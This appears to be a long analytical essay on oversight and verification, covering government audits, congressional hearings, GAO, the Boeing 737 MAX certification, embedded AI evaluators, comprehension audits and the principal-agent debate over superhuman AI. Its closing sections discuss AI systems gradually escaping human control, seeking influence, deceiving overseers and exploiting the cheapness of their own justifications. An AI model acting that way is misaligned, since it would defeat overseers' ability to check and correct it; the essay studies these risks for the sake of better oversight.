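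The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but made no difference to missing materials, which account for most of the cost. A villager who had worked without pay while officials billed the project for his wages had a personal reason to complain. Thicker gravel would have helped everyone a little, so each villager could leave complaining to others, as Gailmard's committees do with audits.

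Olken thinks incentives explain this better than ignorance, because villagers' suspicions of corruption rose with overpricing of materials but not with missing wages. But their suspicions didn't rise with missing quantities of material either, and almost all the missing money came from inflated quantities, so the villagers may not have known how much rock a road needs. Either way, the people who used the road were a poor substitute for an auditor, and Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost.

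### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. By early 2015 it had audited 1,949 of them. Ten to fifteen auditors spent a week or two in each place, examining a random selection of projects from the previous three or four years. They looked at accounts, visited building sites and checked that services such as school lunches were being provided.

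In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2017), Avis, Ferraz and Finan asked whether an audit changes what officials do afterwards. Their data recorded corruption only where auditors had looked, so they used municipalities that the lottery had selected more than once. Within each round, they compared previously audited municipalities with those being audited for the first time. The lottery had made the two groups similar in other respects.

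Municipalities that had been audited before committed about 8 per cent fewer acts of corruption. The researchers found no effect on mismanagement, such as incomplete forms and badly stored medical equipment. Fear of prosecution can stop a mayor from using fake receipts, but it does much less to improve a clerk's competence.

A past audit matters even though every municipality in a state faces the same chance of the next one. Mayors don't know how many lotteries the government will hold, and the number has varied between one and seven a year. Avis and colleagues suggest that mayors judge the risk from their own experience and their neighbours'. In municipalities with a local AM radio station, each audited neighbour reduced corruption by a further 7.5 per cent, but a neighbour's audit made no difference where there was no local media.

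They also built a mathematical model to separate the possible reasons for the fall. Voters might remove corrupt mayors, or mayors might behave better to win re-election or because they fear the courts. In the model, the threat of legal punishment accounts for 72 per cent of the reduction. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, but other evidence also suggests that legal punishment matters. A past audit raised the chance of a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by about 20 per cent, and most of that increase came in places with their own court district.

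In simulations with the same model, a 10 per cent increase in the chance of an audit would reduce corruption by 9.3 per cent among mayors in their second term, who can't run again. A 10 per cent increase in legal costs would reduce it by 9.8 per cent. An overseer who can't carry out more audits could therefore get a similar result by punishing more of what she finds.

Unpredictability seems to matter too. Avis and colleagues contrast their result with a study of Puerto Rico, where mayors could anticipate the audits. Audits published there shortly before an election reduced corruption only temporarily.

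### Hearings and repeated failures

Congressional committees choose which problems to hold hearings on, rather than picking them at random, and may prefer those that are unusually bad or unusually easy to fix. A problem that disappears after a hearing might therefore have disappeared anyway.

Feinstein illustrates this with the US road safety agency, which Congress had ordered in 2000 to improve tyre safety. By 2002 an inspector general had criticised the agency for missing deadlines for a defects database and a rule on tyre-pressure warnings, making inconsistent decisions about recalls, and going over budget. At a hearing, a House subcommittee attacked the agency over the two missed deadlines but didn't raise the other problems. The agency soon finished the database, but the rule was still unfinished more than two years later. It also dealt with the inconsistent recalls, by having its analysts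 review one another's work, but it kept overspending. The agency therefore fixed one of the two problems raised at the hearing and one of the two that weren't, but having analysts review each other's work is far easier than writing a technical rule that car makers dislike.

To make fairer comparisons, Feinstein collected 14,431 criticisms of agencies, drawn from inspectors general, GAO's lists of major problems and newspaper editorials. He recorded whether Congress held a hearing on the subject within a year and whether the same kind of criticism of the same agency reappeared in the year after that. A computer program then paired each problem that got a hearing with a similar one that didn't, based on eleven characteristics, including the subject, the amount of press attention and how closely the committee's politics matched the agency's.

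Problems that received a hearing were 18.5 per cent less likely to recur. Agencies are criticised for about 656 problems a year, and Feinstein estimates that hearings prevent 47 of them from recurring the next year.

Pairing can only adjust for recorded differences. If committees can tell from private conversations that an agency is about to give way, and hold their hearings then, the hearings will look more effective than they are. The measure of success is also indirect, since a criticism can disappear either because the agency solved the problem or because the inspector general and the newspapers turned to other issues.

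### Sampling a year's payments

Improper payments are a kind of failure that is easier to measure, because federal agencies have to estimate them every year. A payment is improper if the agency should not have made it or paid the wrong amount. Examples include a tax refund issued without the required checks and a Medicare payment for treatment that reviewers later find unnecessary.

Agencies can't recheck every payment, so staff draw a random sample of the previous year's payments and try to confirm that each was correct. Suppose a programme made 10 million payments of equal size, and reviewers find that 60 in a sample of 1,000 were improper. The estimated rate is 6 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points. The size of the programme hardly affects this margin, so reviewers can measure common errors by checking relatively few payments.

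GAO's *Payment Integrity* (2026) reports that 15 agencies estimated $186 billion in improper payments across 64 programmes for the 2025 fiscal year, of which about $153 billion was overpayments. Six programmes had error rates above 25 per cent. GAO thinks some errors go undetected or unreported, and the total leaves out some programmes known to be at risk, including the main cash benefit for poor families, for which administrators produced no estimate.

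The estimates are a poor guide to fraud. Many improper payments are honest mistakes or lack a document, while a skilled fraudster supplies every document. If a gang submits 500 false claims among those 10 million payments, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5 per cent chance of including even one, and the reviewer may pass it because the paperwork is in order. GAO has separately estimated that fraud costs the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, more than all the improper payments that agencies reported for 2025. The two figures cover different years and programmes, but they suggest that much fraud never appears in the samples.

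*Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) used the estimates to test whether hearings work. Both parties want fewer improper payments and Congress has held dozens of hearings on them, so there is little doubt about what legislators wanted. The paper compared each agency's error rate before and after its officials testified, controlling for lasting differences between agencies and for anything that affected all agencies in the same year.

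Measured error rates tended to rise in the year of a hearing. Ban and Hill think agencies were looking harder for mistakes, which is plausible because staff do the sampling after the year has ended. In later years the rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points a year for the agency as a whole, or 0.17 for individual programmes. For a federal highway programme that misspent $697 million in 2021, a reduction of 0.2 points would save $99 million and leave about $598 million misspent.

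Committees might call witnesses after an unusually bad year, in which case an agency's error rate would probably improve without a hearing. Ban and Hill checked this and found that changes in the error rate didn't predict whether an agency would face a hearing. Their estimate of the improvement in the years after a hearing is still fragile. One alternative calculation put it at 1.5 points. Another, designed to avoid a known bias when agencies face hearings at different times, showed no substantial effect, though with a wide margin of error.

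The average error rate among the programmes that had to report one was 4.0 per cent in 2005 and 5.9 per cent in 2021, so two decades of attention from Congress didn't solve the problem. Ban and Hill are more pessimistic than Feinstein partly because they measure something harder to change. A hearing can force an agency to finish an overdue database, but it does less to improve the accuracy of millions of separate payments, which depends on old computers, complicated rules and what applicants choose to reveal.

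### How GAO audits without redoing the work

GAO had the equivalent of 3,556 full-time staff in the 2025 fiscal year, far too few to repeat the work of a government that employs about two million civilians. Its auditors instead compare what an agency does with what it ought to do. Under GAO's published auditing standards, a full finding includes the rule or good practice that applies, what the auditors observed, why the two differ, and what harm results. Auditors read files, interview officials, test samples of records and sometimes visit sites. They then recommend changes and check over several years whether the agency makes them.

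An auditor who checks work against a rule or good practice doesn't need much of the expertise that replicating the work would require. She doesn't have to know how to run an insurance scheme to discover that an agency never checked whether the relatives on its employees' health insurance were eligible. She is in a weaker position if there is no accepted practice to compare with.

GAO also depends on others to point it towards problems. GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* states that 96 per cent of the resources for its audits and studies in 2025 went to work that Congress had requested or required. This keeps the work relevant to legislators, but it leaves at most 4 per cent of those resources for problems that no committee has heard of.

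GAO credits its work with $62.7 billion in financial benefits in the 2025 fiscal year, or about $68 for every dollar it cost, and says agencies and Congress typically carry out more than 70 per cent of its recommendations. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* gives an average return of $116 per dollar over ten years.

These figures are weak evidence that GAO caused the savings. Its staff decide which savings to claim, and nobody can observe what the government would have done without the audit. The same report lists provisions of a 2025 tax and spending law that GAO's work contributed to, including limits on how states fund their share of Medicaid. CBO expected those limits to save $191 billion over a decade, but legislators who wanted to cut Medicaid spending had other reasons to pass them. An agency may accept a recommendation because it had already planned the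 change, and auditors who care about their success rate may favour recommendations that are easy to accept.

GAO's claimed return of $68 per dollar is doubtful, but GAO would still pay for itself if its work had caused only 1.5 per cent of the savings it claims, provided those savings are real. The figure also leaves out waste that officials avoid because they expect an audit, and the experiments in Java and Brazil suggest this may be considerable. It doesn't measure how well GAO's auditors find the most serious problems, since a problem they miss produces no recommendation and doesn't lower the figure.

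### The Boeing 737 MAX

In one well-documented case, reviewers certified the Boeing 737 MAX but missed a fatal fault. One of these aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new aircraft design, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. Boeing had held a broad authorisation since 2009 that let its employees approve designs and test results for the FAA while Boeing paid their salaries. The transportation department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016. An FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500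 Boeing employees with this authority.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in certain manoeuvres. In the original design, the system acted only in rare, high-speed conditions and could move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface on the tail, by 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. It could now act on the reading of a single sensor, and act again after the pilot corrected it.

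According to the inspector general, Boeing had presented MCAS as a small modification to an existing system, so FAA engineers gave it little attention. The FAA's flight-test staff learned of the 2016 revision to MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they hadn't.

Boeing also withheld a test result. Its safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and called the outcome catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's final report on the MAX (September 2020). At least four Boeing employees with authority to act for the FAA knew about this, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees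 who answered said they had perceived undue pressure.

### Whether expertise or disclosure would have caught it

The best evidence on this comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators that reported in October 2019. The panel found that Boeing never presented MCAS to the FAA as one complete function in its documents. It believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully known how MCAS worked, they would probably have demanded a special analysis, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's other means of raising the nose.

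On this account, the FAA had enough expertise to recognise the danger but lacked the information. The panel also criticised the office overseeing Boeing for having too few engineers and too little experience. More staff might have asked better questions, but they would still have been assessing an outdated description.

Redoing Boeing's analysis might not have helped either. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to MCAS in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure that would activate it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several alarms, which distracted the crew. A regulator who repeated the tests under the same assumptions would have got the same reassuring result. Boeing had all the relevant expertise, and one of its engineers had asked in 2015 whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

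The FAA's response between the two crashes is evidence against relying on disclosure alone. After the first crash, the agency knew far more about MCAS, and in December 2018 its analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nothing changed. The agency decided that a warning to pilots would reduce the risk enough while Boeing prepared new software, but the second crash came three months after the estimate.

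A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's delegation system was sound, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have led to closer scrutiny. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. The law also barred the FAA from delegating certain decisions about new critical features until it had reviewed the assumptions about how pilots would behave.

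Full disclosure in 2016 would probably have helped more than a larger staff, because people able to answer the right question would have known to ask it. But someone at the FAA would still have had to doubt the four-second assumption, which requires knowing how pilots react under stress.

### Common faults, rare faults and bad judgements

Sampling suits the faults in the Java roads because they were widespread and physical. A gravel layer that is too thin is usually so in many places, and when an official bills for rock he never bought, the road contains less rock than the accounts record. Broken rules also leave traces that an auditor can check against a written standard, and frequent errors turn up in almost any reasonable sample of payments.

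The fault in the MAX had none of these features. MAX aircraft had made roughly half a million flights before regulators grounded them, and two of those flights had ended in a crash, so a random sample of flights would almost certainly have missed both. Rare faults are usually easier to find by studying a system's design than by watching it operate, but this requires someone who understands the design.

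An auditor can examine the right document and still miss an error of judgement. A safety analysis that wrongly assumes a four-second response can have every signature, follow the accepted method and contain no arithmetical mistakes, so an auditor who checked only the procedure would pass it.

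## How much expertise a verifier must keep

To doubt Boeing's four-second assumption, a regulator needed to know something about pilots but not how to design an aircraft. The three positions differ on how much of the agent's knowledge an overseer needs. Even people who favour checks that take little effort need somebody who can choose a suitable check, understand its result and report it freely.

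### The least a verifier needs

An overseer needs to know roughly how the work could go wrong in order to choose a check, since random sampling works for finding gravel that was laid too thin but not for finding a rare design fault. She also can't understand a result without knowing what it leaves open. For example, the committee that reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof saw that a correctly proved theorem was slightly too weak. The overseer must also be able to publish an unwelcome result, and her readers must believe she would have published the opposite result if she had found it.

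An organisation can lose these abilities without anyone noticing. An audit office that loses its best people can publish as many reports as before by asking easier questions, and if it finds fewer faults, the agencies it audits will appear to have improved. Agents' behaviour can change abruptly, because once auditors spot too few faults, they can't deter cheating even if they examine every case.

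### Fewer people working for Congress

Congress hired many experts in the 1970s and let many of them go in the 1990s. *Vital Statistics on Congress*, a compilation from the Brookings Institution and the American Enterprise Institute, reports about 700 House committee staff in 1970 and about 2,000 in the late 1980s. When Republicans took control in 1995, they cut the number by nearly 40 per cent in a year, to about 1,250. It was slightly lower in 2015.

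The support agencies shrank too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) had about 5,300 employees in 1979. It lost 39 per cent of its staff between 1992 and 1997 and has regained only a small part of it. The Congressional Research Service went from about 850 people in 1979 to about 600 in 2015, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed. Only the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) grew, from about 200 people to about 270.

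Federal spending grew over the same period, and after adjusting for inflation it is now between four and five times as high per GAO employee as in 1979. This ratio exaggerates the decline in GAO's capacity for oversight, because much of the growth in spending is in pensions and interest payments, which need less scrutiny per dollar than a new weapon does. Some of the lost jobs were also probably clerical, and computers have made the remaining staff more productive.

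Research suggests that the cuts matter, though it measures Congress's power better than the quality of its checks. In *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* (2016), Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower studied executive orders from 1905 to 2013. Presidents facing a hostile Congress issued fewer orders when it had plenty of staff and money, and more when it had little, apparently to get around it. But the low-capacity years mostly came before the middle of the century, and much else about the presidency changed after that.

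The experience of staff seems to matter as well as their number. Jesse Crosson and colleagues found in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking* (2020) that members with more experienced staff got further with their bills. But able legislators may attract more experienced staff, and passing bills is a different skill from noticing that an agency's estimate is wrong.

### Who should lead GAO

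The comptroller general, who heads GAO, serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. By law, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three candidates to the president. According to GAO's *Comptroller General*, the president "typically" nominates one of them, and the Senate then votes.

Gene Dodaro left the post in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Brown, has been acting head since then. Long vacancies are normal. Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor* (2025) describes one from 1996 to 1998 and another that began in 2008 and lasted more than two years.

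The dispute began after Democrats won control of the next Congress in November 2026. Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the committee responsible for the nomination, asked for candidates. *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026) reports that members had 24 hours to find some, whereas the previous search had taken more than a year. On 16 November President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on Paul's committee, said the commission never met to discuss candidates.

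GAO has accused OMB more often than any other office of breaking the 1974 law against withholding money that Congress has appropriated. *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that in September GAO found the cancellation of $810 million in spending illegal. Russell Vought, Ueland's superior at OMB, has said that GAO shouldn't exist. As comptroller general, Ueland would rule on actions he had helped oversee and decide whether to sue the administration on Congress's behalf.

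Ueland told senators at his hearing that he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody" (Bracken, 2026, *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*). He argued that his experience at OMB would be useful, and gave GAO a "medium" grade because 30 problems remained on its list of high-risk programmes. There is a case for an outsider, since GAO's return on investment and its success in getting agencies to act promptly both declined between 2019 and 2024 by its own measures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Should Reform the Government Accountability Office for the Twenty-First Century*. Paul also complained that waste and fraud had grown under Dodaro, although he blamed Congress for ignoring GAO's recommendations, which a new comptroller general could not change.

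The opponents' best argument holds even if Ueland is honest. Most senators can't check GAO's legal reasoning, so they rely on GAO having no stake in the answer. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party regards GAO's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss" (quoted in Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Auditors could then keep doing careful work that nobody used.

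Vought says GAO has already reached that point, and that its legal findings depend on which party holds the White House. Some of GAO's rulings fit his claim. It found in 2020 that Trump's officials had illegally withheld aid to Ukraine, and in 2021 that President Biden's officials had acted lawfully in delaying money for the border wall. But it also found in 2014 that President Obama's Pentagon had broken the law by spending money to transfer five prisoners from Guantánamo. Three rulings are too few to settle the matter, and judging whether the Ukraine and border-wall cases really differed requires knowledge of budget law. A senator without that knowledge has more reason to trust a comptroller general whom both parties helped to choose. James Lankford, a Republican on the committee, said the White House seemed to have followed the letter of the law but that he wasn't completely sure about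 its spirit.

The committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, along party lines. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, then blocked his inclusion in a single vote on many nominees. Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026), which relays reports from other outlets, states that on 4 December Tillis again refused to speed up the nomination because nobody had consulted the Democrats. Republican leaders must now decide whether to use some of their few remaining days on the nomination. John Curtis, another Republican, had expressed doubts but now supports Ueland after receiving assurances about GAO's independence. If the nomination stalls, Democrat Maggie Hassan, who takes over the committee in January, plans to look for someone acceptable to both parties.

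### The proposed cuts to GAO

An agency can remain formally independent but lose the money it needs to act independently. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut GAO's budget by 25 per cent and stop the comptroller general from suing over withheld money unless Congress specifically authorised it. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, reports that Senate Republicans responded in November with a draft that leaves out the restriction on lawsuits and would raise the budget by nearly 6 per cent, to $860 million.

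GAO's budget for 2026 was a little over $810 million, and the House bill would reduce it to about $610 million. If staff fell in proportion, GAO would lose nearly 900 people. Neither the House bill nor the Senate draft had become law by mid-November, and the temporary funding that both would replace expires on 11 December. The Senate draft makes the full cut less likely, but Congress could also pass another temporary measure and leave the decision to the next Congress.

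### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of GAO, but some have begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access much like that of Anthropic employees. Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

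OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI systems: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements deal with the problem CBO's analysts had with Golden Dome and the FAA had with Boeing, where the agent held the information. The restrictions on publishing are fairly mild if the companies apply them as described. The agreed scope may matter more, because readers can see a redaction in a report but may not learn about a question the assessors had no right to ask.

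Bank examiners also have a legal right of access, whereas METR needs the company's consent. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) question how freely evaluators can criticise companies whose voluntary cooperation they depend on, particularly when there are so few of them. Anthropic has itself called for governments to make this kind of access compulsory.

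Legal powers alone wouldn't be enough. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervision had failed. He reported in 2009 that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, which they depended on for information. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors between teams, which makes deference less likely but requires each auditor to keep learning unfamiliar work.

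### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also need employees who will tell them where to look. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

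The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. A company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information, and an employee can break it while doing useful work. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, colleagues who don't know exactly what the rule prohibited may decide to tell evaluators less. In Lupia and McCubbins's terms, the dismissals raise the expected penalty for giving true information as well as false. OpenAI could limit the damage by stating precisely what employees may tell its embedded assessors.

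### Learning less by using AI

Companies can also lose the expertise to check AI's work because their staff stop doing that work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983, when factories and power stations were automating. Operators who only watch a machine get little practice at the work, yet they are supposed to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill.

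In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested whether something similar happens to programmers. They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete short tasks with a software library they hadn't used before, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a test on the library without help.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 per cent on the test, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

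Participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better on the test than those who had it write the code, but participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The experiment measured learning over about an hour, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers lose what they already know, or that beginners fail to catch up over several years.

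### Where future checkers come from

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a related argument to whole professions. In its model, AI makes it ever cheaper to carry out any task whose results people can measure, but the cost of verifying those results falls much more slowly because verification depends on human time and experience. The amount of work people can check then limits how much AI work they can safely use.

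Catalini and colleagues model the expertise needed for checking as a stock that people build up by doing routine work. A junior accountant, for example, learns to spot a strange account by reconciling hundreds of them. If AI takes over the reconciling, the firm saves a junior salary now but has fewer senior accountants later. They call this the missing junior loop. They add that senior staff may also deplete the stock by turning what they know into training data for the systems that replace them.

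The loss would be slow to appear. Suppose a profession has 1,000 qualified checkers who each work for 25 years, so 40 retire every year and 40 new ones replace them. Training takes five years. If firms halve their recruitment today, there will still be 1,000 checkers in five years. The number then falls by 20 a year. Fifteen years from today it reaches 800, and firms that notice the shortage have to wait five more years for extra recruits to qualify. Each firm also has reason to let its competitors pay for the training and then hire the people they train, much as Gailmard's committees leave audits to one another.

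Catalini and colleagues warn that if AI is used to check AI to make up the shortage, the systems may share blind spots and so create false confidence. They are more hopeful about using AI to train people, such as through simulated cases that let a beginner see in months what used to take years. Shen and Tamkin's results are consistent with both worry and hope about AI's effect on learning, since AI users learned less on average but some ways of using it did little harm. Catalini and colleagues' argument is still a theory, and it assumes that people learn mainly by doing routine work. Juniors might learn as much by reviewing AI's work with an expert beside them, if their employers were willing to pay for the expert's time.

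### People are reading less of the code

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that human review of software had weakened. They studied 2,135 public code repositories from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Programmers propose changes to these repositories, which others can review and comment on before they are accepted.

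The share of changes that a second person had formally reviewed held steady at about 80 per cent where there was no sign of AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower where there was, but this gap disappeared when each contributor had equal weight. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter, people had reviewed about half of the changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by 2026, or about 40 per cent if the comparison keeps to the same active projects.

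By June 2026, the number of human review comments per thousand lines had also fallen, to 46 per cent of its early 2024 level for changes without detected AI use and to 36 per cent for changes with it. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code. These figures suggest that reviewers were writing at least as many comments as before but spreading them over far more code. The estimate is rough because the figures cover somewhat different sets of changes.

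Comments are an imperfect measure of attention. Automated tools may now catch the small errors that reviewers used to mention, and AI systems may write longer code to do the same job. People also hide their use of AI in some projects. The leading companies' code is not public, but they show signs of the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

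### Comprehension audits

Their remedy is a comprehension audit, which tests the people instead of the product. Independent auditors choose a piece of AI research or development, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for it. Even if AI did most of the work, whoever directed it and accepted the results must be able to explain it.

The auditors work inside the company for an extended period. They choose some pieces of work at random and others because they are important or show signs of hasty review. They study the code, documents and results before telling the team which work they chose, then call a meeting with too little notice for the team to learn the material from scratch.

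The meeting resembles a doctoral oral examination and might last up to 90 minutes. The team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work. Different people can answer different questions, as long as someone can answer each one.

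There are three tiers of required understanding:

- **Deep understanding** covers the design, how the software behaves, and the process and decisions that led to it.
- **Familiarity** is enough for the main findings and the analysis of results.
- **Limited understanding** is acceptable for the inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour, which nobody in the industry can fully explain.

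The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause all releases that depend on the work, including internal ones, until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures suspend the whole unit's right to release. The team can appeal to a review board, and nobody should face discipline for a poor result, because fear of discipline would give staff more reason to hide what they don't know.

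A modest number of random audits can detect a widespread problem. If a quarter of all pieces of work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5 per cent would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The proposal is therefore best at catching a general decline and, like other spot checks, can miss a case where one team has lost track of one critical system.

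No company has tried these audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that their grading criteria are immature, and they suggest starting with a trial in which a failure has no binding consequences. The audits also do not establish whether the work is safe. Boeing's engineers understood MCAS well enough to pass an examination on its design, but they still relied on a wrong assumption about pilots.

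### Does this bring replication back?

One could object that a rule requiring people to understand everything important in an AI system's work abandons verification, because it requires nearly as much expertise as replication. The auditors must be as well qualified as specialists in the field, and the team being audited must understand the design deeply.

The objection is right about expertise but less so about effort. Suppose that with AI, five programmers can produce what fifty used to write by hand, and that understanding a piece of code takes a fifth as long as writing it. Redoing all the work without AI would take fifty people, while understanding it would take ten. The auditors add little to this because they examine only a sample. But the company would need those ten in addition to the five who produce the code, so it would have to employ three times as many programmers or accept a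 third of the output, and would lose a large part of what it gained from AI. Understanding only the important parts would take fewer people, if somebody could tell in advance which parts were important.

Comprehension audits therefore take less work than replication but more than the simpler checks. An overseer can sometimes accept work without following it. For example, she can accept a computer-checked proof as long as she understands the statement it proves. The case for requiring understanding is strongest for work without such a proof, which includes most AI research. If a team has another kind of reliable check, an auditor could reasonably ask the team to explain that check instead of every line of the work.

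The requirement also assumes that people could understand the work if they took the time. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before the work becomes too difficult for experts, and their data on code review concern volume. Slowing down solves the volume problem. But if the work became too difficult, more time wouldn't help, and nobody would be qualified to conduct the examination. Teams that answered honestly would then fail every audit, and the company would have to stop releasing the work or drop the rule.

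## Whether what works on agencies would work on AI of far greater ability

Most evidence about oversight comes from people overseeing other people. Pentagon estimators and Boeing's engineers knew more than the officials checking them, but they worked at roughly the same speed as those officials, could lose their jobs, and could not copy themselves. None of these three limits would hold for an AI system far more capable than any person, and researchers disagree about how much of what economists and legislatures have learned about oversight would still apply.

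### The exchange over principal-agent theory

In 2019 Paul Christiano described how people might lose control of AI gradually. Trial and error works well for goals people can measure quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't establish whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Christiano expected AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goals, so that companies and police forces would increasingly pursue measurable substitutes for what people want. He also feared that influence-seeking systems would come to dominate, and that people would eventually be unable to recover from a widespread failure.

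The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this didn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent who knows things that the principal doesn't can earn an "agency rent", which is pay beyond what the principal would have to offer if she could see everything. Hanson thought rents probably grow in proportion to the value of the work. If an agent produces $100 of value and keeps $10 as rent, a better agent might produce $200 and keep $20, and the principal would gain $180 instead of $90. He added that economists had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal, and that their models typically assume perfectly rational agents. He doubted that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with abler advisers, and thought that anyone who considered AI a special case should have to argue for that view.

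In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong answered with examples of real monarchs deposed by their own officials. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector, the future Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents whom strong institutions punish for going too far, and that people can't count on institutions being able to punish powerful AI systems.

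A commenter objected that Armstrong had cherry-picked his examples, and that the useful comparison is between how often advisers depose child rulers and how often they depose adult ones. Neither Armstrong nor Hanson counted these cases. Even a careful count would provide little evidence about AI, because a child king's advisers are no cleverer than an adult king's.

Hanson's point about perfectly rational agents is less reassuring than it sounds. The models usually make the principal perfectly rational too, and economists have written very few models in which a weak principal faces a far more capable agent. The models also usually assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Lupia and McCubbins's legislator doesn't know what the agency has proposed, but she knows that it lies on a line from 0 to 1. If her ideal policy is 0.4, the worst possible outcome is 0.6 away. A much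 more capable agent might find an option that isn't on the line, and a model that omits such options can't measure their danger.

Agency rents also measure only what an agent gains from a job, not what it does with the gains. Christiano's scenario could happen with ordinary rents if AI systems accumulate them and later use them to gain influence. Hanson is right that greater ability doesn't by itself make an agent worse for the principal. But economists have hardly studied the case that worries Christiano, so their failure to find a problem is weak evidence that there isn't one.

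The theory may be more useful for its concepts than for its predictions. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information and conflicting goals cause the same kind of trouble among AI systems as among people. It also points out that terms AI researchers have recently coined for deception, such as "deferred subversion", already have definitions in mechanism design, the economics of designing rules for self-interested participants.

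### Costly action and penalties for lying

Lupia and McCubbins's four conditions for learning from an informant can be applied to AI, but costly action carries over least well. An agency may spend months preparing a rule, but an AI system can write a 300-page justification in minutes, and whoever asked for it pays for the computing. An overseer can therefore learn very little about the system's goals from the fact that a document is long and thorough.

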